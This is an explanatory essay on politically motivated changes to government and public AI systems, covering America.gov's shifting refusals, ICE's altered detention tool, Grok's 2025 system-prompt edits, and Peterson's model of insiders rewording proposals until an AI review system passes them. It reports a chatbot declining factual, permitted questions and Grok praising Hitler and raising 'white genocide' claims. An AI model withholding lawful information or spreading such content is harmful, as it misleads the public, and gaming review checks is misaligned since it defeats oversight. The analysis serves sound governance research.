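Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the White House's National Design Studio built America.gov, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok supply the models. The site draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages behind each answer. So far it mainly answers questions, but the administration plans to let people use it to apply for services such as Medicare in 2027, when a missing answer could do them more harm.

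Reporters first asked the chatbot about subjects on which Trump disputes the record. It named Joe Biden as the winner in 2020 and cited the National Archives' count of 306 electoral votes to 232, according to TheWrap's *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*. It also said that Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration drew a bigger crowd than Trump's in 2017. The Associated Press was testing the site during the launch event. Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that, while Trump was still speaking, the chatbot began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions" about the election. It gave the same reply to questions about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.

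On the second day the answers depended on the subject and on who was asking.

| Subject | September 29 | September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in the 2020 election, or who won it | No fraud large enough to change the result; Biden won | Refusals for some users, the first-day answer for others |
| Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Not a historic high | AFP got a "no"; CNN's Daniel Dale got a refusal |
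| How many people will lose Medicaid and other services under Trump's budget law | 10.4 million people will lose health insurance by 2034 | Refusal |

The French news agency AFP asked the chatbot about election fraud on both days. The second reply was "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections," according to AFP's report, which The Straits Times published as *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* reports that Dale, a fact-checker, got a similar refusal.

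The Medicaid refusal matters most to people who use public services. The 10.4 million figure came from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of laws for both parties. People who might lose coverage have a practical reason to want it. On the second day the chatbot replied that it did not provide estimates of how legislation would change benefits. It also stopped saying whether the law had made the poorest Americans poorer, and stopped citing a study of how many children might die after cuts to foreign aid.

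The two conflicting reports on inflation may both be right. Dale asked the chatbot whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, while AFP asked whether the worst had happened under Biden. The chatbot's answer to AFP cited the official price index. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that the response sometimes changed with the wording of the question and with the user. At about 9:15 on the second morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won in 2020, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had. By late afternoon Lotz was getting the first day's answers again.

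### Whether anyone changed the settings

In their headlines, several outlets blame the White House or Trump for the refusals, but their reporting is more cautious. The New Republic writes only that someone at GSA "appears" to have adjusted the chatbot. AFP called it unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. According to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), the White House responded on launch day, promising that the site would "continue to be updated" with accurate information. That wording is compatible with a deliberate edit but doesn't confirm one.

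David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A factual question on a charged subject may be so close to what the model treats as too political that it answers only some of the time. Gemini and Grok may also differ in what they treat as too political. Or the site may be serving stored copies of earlier answers, which it keeps for up to two hours.

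Stored answers can't explain everything. If the two-hour limit held, no answer from launch day was still stored at 9:15 the next morning, so the chatbot must have been producing both answers and refusals that day. Chance is harder to rule out. At least six outlets or individuals got a plain answer about the 2020 election on launch day. If the chatbot had been refusing half of such questions from the start, the chance of all six getting answers would have been 1 in 64. But several of them could have received the same stored answer, and anyone who got a refusal that day had no story to publish.

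If somebody ordered a change, it was almost certainly to the system prompt or to a filter around the model, because retraining a model takes longer than a speech. The wording of the refusals also changed to fit the question, with the model declining to give "estimates of deaths from legislation" in one case and election results in another. That looks more like a model applying a general instruction than a fixed message triggered by a keyword, though the instruction could have been there since launch.

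GSA didn't immediately answer Lotz's questions about the site's guardrails, and no official explanation appears to have followed. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* reports that in an interview later that autumn, Mary Bati of the National Design Studio described the chatbot as constantly iterating. She also said that the White House, her studio and GSA "don't own" the services behind it, which belong to agencies such as the State Department. But those agencies don't control what the chatbot declines to discuss. GSA or a new administration could restore the answers in an afternoon, while members of the public can only ask the chatbot again.

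Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy, found the site basically reliable in his own tests, but in *America.gov* he predicts that it will become less so as the administration rewrites the websites it draws on. He gives the example of a colleague who asked whether vaccines cause autism and got no useful answer, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention no longer publishes reliable information about this. Undoing these rewrites takes longer than editing a prompt, since a new government has to find and correct every altered page. Moynihan also warns that if half the country comes to see the site as partisan, future governments will drop it.

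### The immigration agency's detention tool

An earlier rewrite did follow an election. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since 2013. The tool scores people officers have arrested on how dangerous they are and how likely they are to disappear, using facts such as their criminal record and family ties, and then makes a recommendation, though it is not a language model. An officer makes the decision, and a supervisor reviews it.

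President Trump took office in January 2017 and ordered stricter detention within a week. By the middle of that year, ICE had reportedly altered the tool so that it could no longer recommend release. The tool still calculated the scores, but when it rated someone a low risk on both counts, it would now either recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

Between 2013 and June 2017, ICE released about 47% of the people it rated low risk in the New York area. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%. The rest waited in jail, often for weeks, until they could see an immigration judge.

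The tool was only partly responsible for this. Officers could still override it, and they had the president's order as well as the tool's new recommendation. Perhaps most of them would have detained the same people if the software hadn't changed. But an officer who wanted to release somebody no longer had the one document that would have supported the decision.

ICE did not publicly announce the change to the software. Reuters reported it in June 2018, about a year later. The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained the release figures through a freedom of information request and, with the Bronx Defenders, sued in early 2020. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the detainees would probably prove that ICE had a blanket policy against release, although the law required it to consider each person's case. He ordered the New York office to stop applying the policy while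 the case continued.

The change took about five months from the inauguration, and a court took nearly three years to interrupt it. Any later administration could have restored the old recommendation much sooner, because the code for it had existed for years. Most of the people in jail couldn't have known that the software had ever been able to make a different recommendation.

### Grok in 2025

The best measurements of a political rewrite come from Grok, a private model that answers the public on Elon Musk's social network, X. Musk can order changes to it without consulting anyone. Three episodes in 2025 involved its system prompt.

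In February, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had edited the prompt without authorization early on May 14, and the company fixed the fault within about a day. It then started publishing Grok's prompts and promised that no employee could change them without review.

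The July episode was different because Musk had publicly said he wanted Grok's politics to change. He had complained that it repeated the mainstream press, including on whether the left or the right was responsible for more political violence. On July 6 the company added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler on X, and the company removed the line that day. It later put most of the blame on a separate update, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend.

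To measure the effect of that summer's revisions, The New York Times put 41 political questions, written by the polling organization NORC, to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social questions such as abortion and discrimination. After one of Grok's answers listed misinformation as a leading threat to Western civilization, Musk apologized for the reply and promised to fix it. By the next day, the answer had changed to low birth rates.

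A few sentences in a prompt can evidently shift a model's politics substantially within days, though not always in the direction the owner wants. The test used only 41 questions, and survey questions with fixed choices may not predict how a model explains a benefit rule. The test also can't distinguish an instruction that adds bias from one that corrects earlier bias, which is what Musk said he was doing.

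For a government, it is more worrying that only xAI could reverse these changes, which it did when the publicity became embarrassing. America.gov now runs partly on Grok. Musk's edits to the prompt on X wouldn't affect the site, because GSA can write its own prompt, but a change that xAI trained into the weights would arrive with the next version GSA accepted.

### What the Trump administration kept from the Biden rules

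New governments do not always discard the AI rules they inherit. The Trump administration replaced its predecessor's memorandum on how agencies may use AI 73 days after taking office, but kept much of its substance. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity "more striking than the change", and Friedler and Selbst's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) came to the same conclusion. Friedler worked on the Biden memorandum and might be inclined to see its influence in the new one, but the Brookings comparison and Langevin's, for the Federation of American Scientists, are independent of hers.

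| | What happened in the Trump memorandum |
|---|---|
| Kept | Chief AI officers and their council, agency governance boards, public inventories, and the duty to stop using a high-risk system that doesn't meet the minimum safeguards |
| Renamed | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, now merged into "high-impact" AI |
| Dropped | Specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination; election systems, many education uses and copying a person's likeness from the list of uses presumed to be high-risk |
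| Loosened | Continuous monitoring, now periodic reassessment on a schedule each agency sets |
| Added | An exemption for small, short pilot projects; public disclosure of waivers |

Friedler and Selbst found that the two versions cover largely the same systems, so the new name changed little by itself. The cuts to the list have more effect. Under the Biden rules, an agency had to treat software that detected cheating by students as high-risk unless it could show otherwise, whereas under the Trump rules it has to decide for itself whether the software meets the general definition. Langevin also thinks agencies can now excuse themselves from a safeguard on broader grounds, though they have to tell the public when they do.

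The continuity came partly from Congress, which had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 requiring the Office of Management and Budget to write guidance on government AI. The 2022 law also required the office to build on an order that Trump had signed in his first term. Revoking the Biden memorandum without replacing it would have put the office in breach of both laws. Agencies had also hired staff and built processes around the old rules. Friedler and Selbst add that a government this size can't function without some document that turns a president's principles into instructions.

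A rule that survives a change of president may protect people less than its survival suggests, because agencies may not have been following it. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could confirm the completion of fewer than 40% of the actions that the main federal AI policies required of agencies.

A more basic limit is that these memoranda govern how agencies check their AI, not what it says about an election or a budget law. The two parties could agree on testing, inventories and a responsible official because each expects to need them. Rules about content have been less stable. The Trump administration removed the Biden rules' specific duties on discrimination and then, in M-26-04, set its own test of ideological neutrality. America.gov's refusals happened while all of the administration's rules were in force. A chatbot that only answers questions may not count as high-impact, because no official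 relies on it to decide a case.

### Telling a politicized rewrite from a change of policy

The speed of a rewrite is a poor guide to whether it is proper. If a benefits assistant is giving claimants the wrong deadline, officials ought to correct it within the hour, and they would do so in the same system prompt where a minister would add a slogan. The Trump memorandum took 73 days and the detention tool about five months, but only the detention tool ended up under a court order.

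It may not be possible to tell from an instruction's text whether it is neutral, either. "Do not provide political commentary" is a reasonable instruction for a government chatbot, and a civil servant answering the phone would follow the same rule. Whether it is neutral depends on what the chatbot treats as political. The rule protects the government if the chatbot declines to estimate how many people will lose Medicaid under a law but estimates how many will pay less tax, and is merely unhelpful if the chatbot declines to estimate either.

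The press tests of America.gov can't distinguish these possibilities, because reporters mostly asked questions whose answers would embarrass Trump. A fair test would pair each of these with a question whose answer would flatter him. For example, testers could ask whether inflation under Biden was the worst in history, and also whether inflation has fallen under Trump. Suppose they wrote 50 pairs on subjects with equally good official data. If the chatbot answered 45 of the flattering questions and 15 of the embarrassing ones, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and it would hardly matter what the prompt said or who wrote it.

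The detention tool doesn't fit either label well. Trump had campaigned on stricter enforcement and won. Raising the tool's standard for release, so that it recommended release for fewer people, would have been an ordinary change of policy, even if opponents thought it cruel. Instead, ICE removed the release recommendation altogether, which fixed the tool's answer before anyone had looked at the case. This didn't favour a party in the way a slogan does, but the law required a decision about each person, and the software could no longer recommend release, one of the two lawful outcomes.

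The Trump memorandum is easier to classify. It gives less weight to discrimination, a political choice that many people oppose but that concerns lawful policy. It has a date and a responsible office, and anybody can compare it with the text it replaced. Opponents can therefore see exactly what changed and campaign to reverse it.

Publishing a change doesn't make it legitimate, though. A minister who publishes an instruction to praise her party has still politicized the assistant. It is better to test whether the changed model treats people and facts alike when they differ only in which party benefits and, for decisions about individuals, whether it can still reach every result the law allows. Neither test requires knowing anyone's motive, which is useful because officials rarely record bad motives.

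### Whether disclosure would have prevented the harm

The detention tool is strong evidence against relying on disclosure alone to deter officials from changes they would be ashamed to see in the news, though many proposals for government AI rely on disclosure for this purpose. Figures to September 2019 show that ICE kept detaining people at nearly the same rate for more than a year after Reuters revealed the change in June 2018. The administration had promised its voters strict detention, so it had no reason to be embarrassed. Disclosure did help lawyers, who learned from it what to ask for and could put the release rates before a judge.

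The evidence from Grok is more mixed. Publishing the prompts let journalists spot the July 6 line before the worst posts appeared, but it didn't prevent those posts. If the company's explanation is right, the instructions that did most of the damage came from an update outside the published text, so even people who had read all of that text would have been surprised. Publicity then brought a quick response, because the company had advertisers and customers and wanted the story to end. A government department is under less pressure from publicity, because claimants can't take their claims to another government.

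A public log of changes to the prompt at America.gov would have shown within minutes whether anyone had altered it, which reporters were still arguing about days later. If nobody had touched the settings, the log would have cleared the officials accused in the headlines. It wouldn't have given the Medicaid figure to the person who asked for it. It also wouldn't have helped with the vaccine question, where the answer is no use to a worried parent even though anyone can already read the source pages.

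Disclosure prevents harm only if somebody sees the change in time, understands its effect and has the power to stop it. In New York, that took the press, a freedom of information request, two legal organizations, a federal judge and detainees whom the court would accept as having been harmed. A person who gets a vague refusal from a chatbot has a much weaker legal claim, and will usually not know that the chatbot answered differently the day before.

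## Whether written, auditable rules restrain the next government

Besides publishing its prompts, a government can write fixed tests that every AI-assisted decision must pass, and keep records so that auditors and courts can find violations. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Andrew Peterson (2026) argues that a later government can use the same tests to find abuses that pass them. He asks what a hostile president could learn from procedure, which McCubbins, Noll and Weingast saw as a way for legislators to protect their bargain from the next president.

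An agency can't defend a refusal in court by showing that a language model's output favoured it. Officials have to turn the model's uncertain output into a decision, using score thresholds, standard reasons and records. This process, called codification, turns broad legal duties into fixed, repeatable tests. A proposed action then either passes review or gets a flag, which delays, changes or blocks it. Peterson calls the boundary between the two the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to whether a model has good values. People inside the government can learn where the boundary lies by proposing actions and seeing which pass.

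Suppose a new minister wants the benefits agency's fraud checks to fall mainly on cities that vote for the opposition. The law forbids choosing claimants by party but lets her set reasonable risk criteria, and an AI system reviews each proposed rule before it takes effect. The system flags a draft that names the cities. It flags another that selects people who recently moved, because that would affect too many students. Her fourteenth draft selects tenants without a written lease, most of whom live in the same cities, and it passes. Officials who had to review all 14 drafts might have realized that she was trying to target opposition cities.

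Peterson calls this "within-form" erosion, because each step follows the required form while the government weakens the checks on its power.

### How the model works

Peterson's mathematical model has three stages. Legislators and agencies first set the safeguards, *r*, through laws, staffing and the division of duties. Institutions then choose the scale of AI use, *x*, which is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and its codification, *s*, which runs from 0 for the least standardized review to 1 for the most. Finally, a new executive inherits the safeguards and the AI system. The executive is autocratic with probability δ and otherwise democratic. A democratic executive serves the public within the inherited rules, while an autocratic one looks for ways to get around them.

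The more cases an AI handles, the more an agency has to codify, because people can check only so many. Suppose the benefits agency decides 20,000 claims a month and its staff can review 1,000. If AI handles half the claims, it can pass one in ten of them to staff. If it handles all of them, it can pass on only one in twenty, and fixed rules have to settle more of the doubtful cases. Peterson expects agencies to codify about as much as their scale requires and often no more.

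An autocrat can succeed through open abuse, such as ordering officials to reject opposition supporters. The probability that this works is *F*₀, and codification lowers it by making violations easier to trace. Or he can succeed through formally compliant erosion, which depends on

μ = μ₀ + η*xs*

Here μ is the average number of moves he finds that pass review, do real damage and last long enough to matter. The term μ₀ covers the moves he could find without standardized AI review, and η measures how many more such review gives him. Better safeguards lower both. His chance of finding at least one such move is

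*p* = 1 − exp(−μ)

where exp(−μ) is the chance of finding none. Democracy fails if either route works, so the total probability of failure under an autocrat is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)exp(−μ)

By failure, Peterson means that courts and watchdogs no longer reliably stop or reverse what the executive does, even if elections continue.

### Why codification helps and then harms

Peterson doesn't estimate any of these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Let μ₀ be 0.05, η be 1 and *x* be 0.5, so half of all decisions go through AI review. Let *F*₀ be 0.4(1 − *s*)², so the chance that open abuse succeeds falls from 40% without codification to zero with full codification.

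| Codification (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds (*F*₀) | Compliant erosion succeeds (*p*) | At least one succeeds (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The first rules stop the crudest abuses. If the agency must record a reason for every refusal, a minister can't easily have it reject her opponents' claims for no reason. Raising *s* from 0 to 0.25 cuts the chance of open abuse by more than 17 percentage points and raises the chance of compliant erosion by 11. By 0.75 hardly any open abuse remains. Going from there to 1 cuts the chance of open abuse by another 2.5 points but raises the chance of compliant erosion by almost 8, because the tests have become so predictable that a draft which passes once will pass again elsewhere.

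More codification raises the total risk when

(1 − *F*₀)η*x* > −*dF*₀/*ds*

The left side is how much an insider gains from further standardization, and the right side is how much further standardization still deters open abuse. If deterrence has diminishing returns, as Peterson assumes, the two sides can cross only once. In this example they cross at about 0.45.

The effect depends heavily on how many decisions go through AI review. If all of them do, the turning point falls to about 0.13, and full codification brings *F* to 0.65, which is much worse than with no codification.

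Peterson also calculates how widely AI review must be used before compliant erosion becomes a serious danger. If the public will tolerate a 20% chance of it under an autocrat, μ has to stay below −ln(1 − 0.2), or about 0.22. The agency reaches that limit when 38% of decisions go through AI review if codification is 0.45, or 17% if codification is full. An agency that adds one office at a time could cross the limit without anyone making a decision that looked important. The formula also treats each office as a separate target, and Peterson warns that the danger grows faster if agencies share tools, because a trick that works in one may work in another.

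### Better records without a more predictable test

Peterson then separates auditability from standardization, which codification usually combines. Auditability is how well an overseer can trace and challenge a decision, and it improves with fuller logs. Standardization is how well an insider can predict the result of a review, and it rises as the agency sends fewer borderline scores to a person. Separating them removes the turning point, because the risk of failure in the model never rises with auditability and never falls with standardization.

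Suppose the agency in the example logs so much that open abuse always fails, but keeps standardization at 0.45. *F* then falls from 0.33 to 0.24. The extra logging gives the courts better evidence, but it doesn't make their test more predictable for the minister.

In practice, the two would be hard to separate this neatly. An auditor can spot a departure from a rule only if there is a rule, and a log of 20,000 individual judgements is difficult to check. Claimants also benefit from standardization, since it gives people with the same facts the same answer. The model includes this benefit in the everyday value of the system, but an agency that sent more borderline claims to officials to make itself less predictable would treat some of those claimants unequally.

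### Fewer attempts, separate review and fast remedies

Peterson describes three safeguards against an insider who keeps trying. The government can limit how many versions of a proposal its leaders may submit. It can separate the people who review proposals from those who carry them out, so that a minister whose proposal passes learns less about what she can do in practice. And it can let courts and complaints bodies reverse a harmful decision quickly, which shortens the decision's effect but doesn't stop it from passing.

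His formula for repeated attempts shows how these combine. Suppose the minister can try 20 versions of a rule at each of ten points in the benefits system, for 200 attempts in all. If one version in 100 passes and could do serious damage, and half of those last long enough to matter, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. Her chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

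| Safeguard | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Five versions at each point instead of 20 | 22% |
| Separate review halves the share of versions that pass and do damage | 39% |
| Faster remedies halve the share that last | 39% |
| All three | 6% |

None of these can reduce the chance to zero. Courts need time to hear evidence, and every government has to submit some drafts. Reviewers also can't cut themselves off completely from operations, because their reviews would be useless if they didn't cover what the law would allow in practice. An honest minister needs to know why her draft was flagged so that she can fix it, but the same explanation also helps a dishonest one.

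An agency could reduce this problem by keeping every draft and giving an independent reviewer the whole series. The minister's rule about written leases looks reasonable by itself, but much less so beside a draft that named the opposition's cities. Peterson expects that internal records, where researchers can get them, would show such repeated rewording. A custodian could hold the records to stop the minister from deleting them.

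A department can expand its use of AI in months, while independent reviewers need a budget, staff and often a new law. Safeguards that were adequate for a pilot may be too weak once the system covers the whole agency, because μ grows with *x* and *s* even if nobody weakens the safeguards. Peterson wants governments to judge a reform by what a future leader could do with it as well as by how many violations it exposes today. He expects his argument to matter most where AI review determines whether an action goes ahead, and least where AI only advises.

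### What a budget crisis leaves behind

When institutions decide how much AI to use, Peterson has them maximize

*U* = λ*G* − *C* − δΩ*F*

*G* is the public value of the system, *C* is its cost, Ω is the loss if democracy fails, and λ is the pressure to modernize. A budget crisis raises λ, so agencies use AI more and codify more, but the safeguards don't change.

After the crisis, a democratic government may want to keep the audit records but make the tests less predictable. This requires rebuilding each workflow, which costs more in larger systems. Peterson shows that if the cost of further repair overtakes its benefit early enough, the government will stop before the system is safe. Suppose the crisis left standardization at 1, with half of decisions going through AI review. To bring the chance of compliant erosion below 20%, the government has to reduce standardization to about 0.35. If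 it runs out of money or interest at 0.6, the chance is still 30%. A later autocrat inherits the partly repaired system, along with any values that persist in the model's weights.

Peterson writes that the political value of repair falls as a government undoes the standardization, but his own formula implies that it rises. In the example, with open abuse already impossible, cutting standardization by 0.01 lowers the risk by 0.29 percentage points at the start and 0.40 points near the safe level. His proof still holds because he assumes that costs eventually exceed benefits. But the model can't show that this is true of real agencies, where it depends on software, contracts and staff.

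### What a published specification gives critics and insiders

A specification covers more than an agency's approval test, but Peterson's distinction is useful for judging which parts of a specification to publish. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are both public.

| Part of a specification | Use to an outside critic | Use to an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and reasons | Something to argue with | Little |
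| Ranking of instructions | Shows who could have caused an answer | Shows which instructions can override which |
| Sample answers to borderline requests | A standard to compare real answers with | Shows how to word a request so that it passes |
| Test questions | Can be run on each new version | Can be used to adjust a prompt until it passes |
| Dated revisions | Show what changed | Little |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public text helps people tell a fault from intended behaviour, and that published rules force any change to be explicit. The summary of the August 2026 revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists the main edits and then mentions "a few other small changes and copy edits". Readers have to find those themselves, which they can do by comparing versions of the source text that OpenAI publishes.

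Critics can also check each other's claims against a published text, though readers may still disagree about who is right. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports Shany's view that the constitution makes a meaningful contribution to transparency, though it could have gone further, and that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of users'. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* says that the company wants Claude to avoid harming the company, but doesn't want Claude to favour its interests when deciding how to help people.

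The examples and tests are the parts most useful to an insider. OpenAI often chooses examples "near an important decision boundary" and usually shows both an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI released for the Model Spec. If the benefits agency adopted a similar fixed public test, the minister's staff could rewrite her slogan about working families until the assistant passed. The agency could publish the rules and last year's questions but withhold this year's questions from the people who write the prompt.

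Keeping the rules secret would harm critics more than insiders. OpenAI says that the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions and that its models don't yet follow the text fully. An official who wants to know what the review system will pass therefore learns more by asking the model 50 times than by reading the document, while a claimant's lawyer may have only the document. This suggests keeping the rules public and limiting how often insiders can test the review system.

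The usual argument for secrecy is that the public will game a rule they can read. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that this happens only when people can change something that affects the decision, easily enough to be worth it, and the change makes them look more eligible than they are. Claimants can't easily change their age or number of children, but a minister can quickly change the justification for a policy. The paper also cites research on Uber drivers who worked together to game the company's software. Uber then closed some of the loopholes, but in a ministry the people who exploit a loophole may also be responsible for closing it.

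OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise wouldn't cover a prompt that the benefits agency wrote for its own assistant, where objectivity is a default that an explicit instruction can override. The minister would at least have to put the instruction in writing, and an auditor with access to the prompt could read it.

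Anthropic relies more on judgement than on fixed rules, but it accepts that clear rules make violations easier to identify and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. This seems to contradict Peterson, though Anthropic and Peterson may have different kinds of rules in mind. Rewording a request does little to get around a flat ban on helping to make biological weapons, but it can do a lot to get around a checklist for choosing fraud criteria, because many such criteria are lawful.

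Anthropic wants Claude to judge most attempts to gain power by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still check the result, and whether anyone is hiding something. Such a model might catch an illegitimate policy that satisfies every formal rule. But an official can learn the limits of a model's judgement by asking repeatedly, as he can with a checklist. If each draft arrives in a new conversation, the model won't know that 13 others came before it. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialized models don't fully fit it, so a government version might behave differently.

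### How much depends on the assumptions

Peterson offers a theory but no data. He predicts that after a change of government, actions that pass review but provoke public dispute will be more common where AI review is broader and more standardized, especially if insiders can try many versions quickly. He also predicts that governments will only partly reverse expansions made in a crisis. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

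His algebra shows that codification can become harmful, but whether it does depends on the numbers. Changing one assumption at a time in the example gives very different results.

| Changed assumption | *F* with no codification | Lowest *F* | *F* with full codification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.33, at *s* = 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Better safeguards halve η | 0.43 | 0.23, at *s* = 0.70 | 0.26 |
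| Erosion takes two successful moves | 0.40 | 0.09, near *s* = 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Full codification settles four-fifths of contested cases | 0.43 | 0.14, at *s* = 1 | 0.14 |
| Codification deters open abuse only weakly, with *F*₀ = 0.4exp(−0.5*s*) | 0.43 | 0.43, at *s* = 0 | 0.56 |

The original example had to turn upwards because, under its formula for *F*₀, the last bit of codification does nothing against open abuse. If an autocrat needs two successful moves, the final increase is small enough that an agency could reasonably ignore it.

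Settling contested cases matters even more. Peterson accepts that codification can settle them, and that his result may then disappear, but he mostly assumes that such disputes persist. That is plausible for questions such as how police should handle a protest, but less so for much of the benefits agency's work, where a clear rule on whether a lodger counts as a tenant can end the argument. The agency should probably fully codify who is entitled to benefits and be more careful with rules that let a minister choose whom to investigate.

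All these values of *F* assume an autocrat has already taken office. If the chance of that is 5%, the overall risk of failure in the original example is 2.1% with no codification, 1.7% at the safest level and 2.1% with full codification. That difference is large when the loss is a country's democracy, but the agency would have to weigh it against years of more consistent decisions for claimants. Peterson includes this trade-off when institutions choose their system, but his results about codification cover only what happens under the autocrat.

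Dividing leaders into autocrats and democrats also leaves out the kind voters are most likely to get. A minister who slips a slogan into the assistant's prompt may not want to end democracy, and nothing she does would count as failure in the model. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that features enabling authoritarian practices, such as centralized data and gaps in oversight, don't divide neatly between democracies and autocracies. A government that wins fair elections may still exploit an approval test, so the danger is probably more common than δ suggests, though usually less severe.

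Peterson's warning also assumes that the autocrat has to work within the tests he inherits. A government that controls the tests can change them, as US immigration officials did with their risk tool in 2017. The warning therefore applies most when a legislature, a custodian or a developer holds the rules and the new government can't rewrite them, because the easiest way around the rules is then to find what passes the tests.
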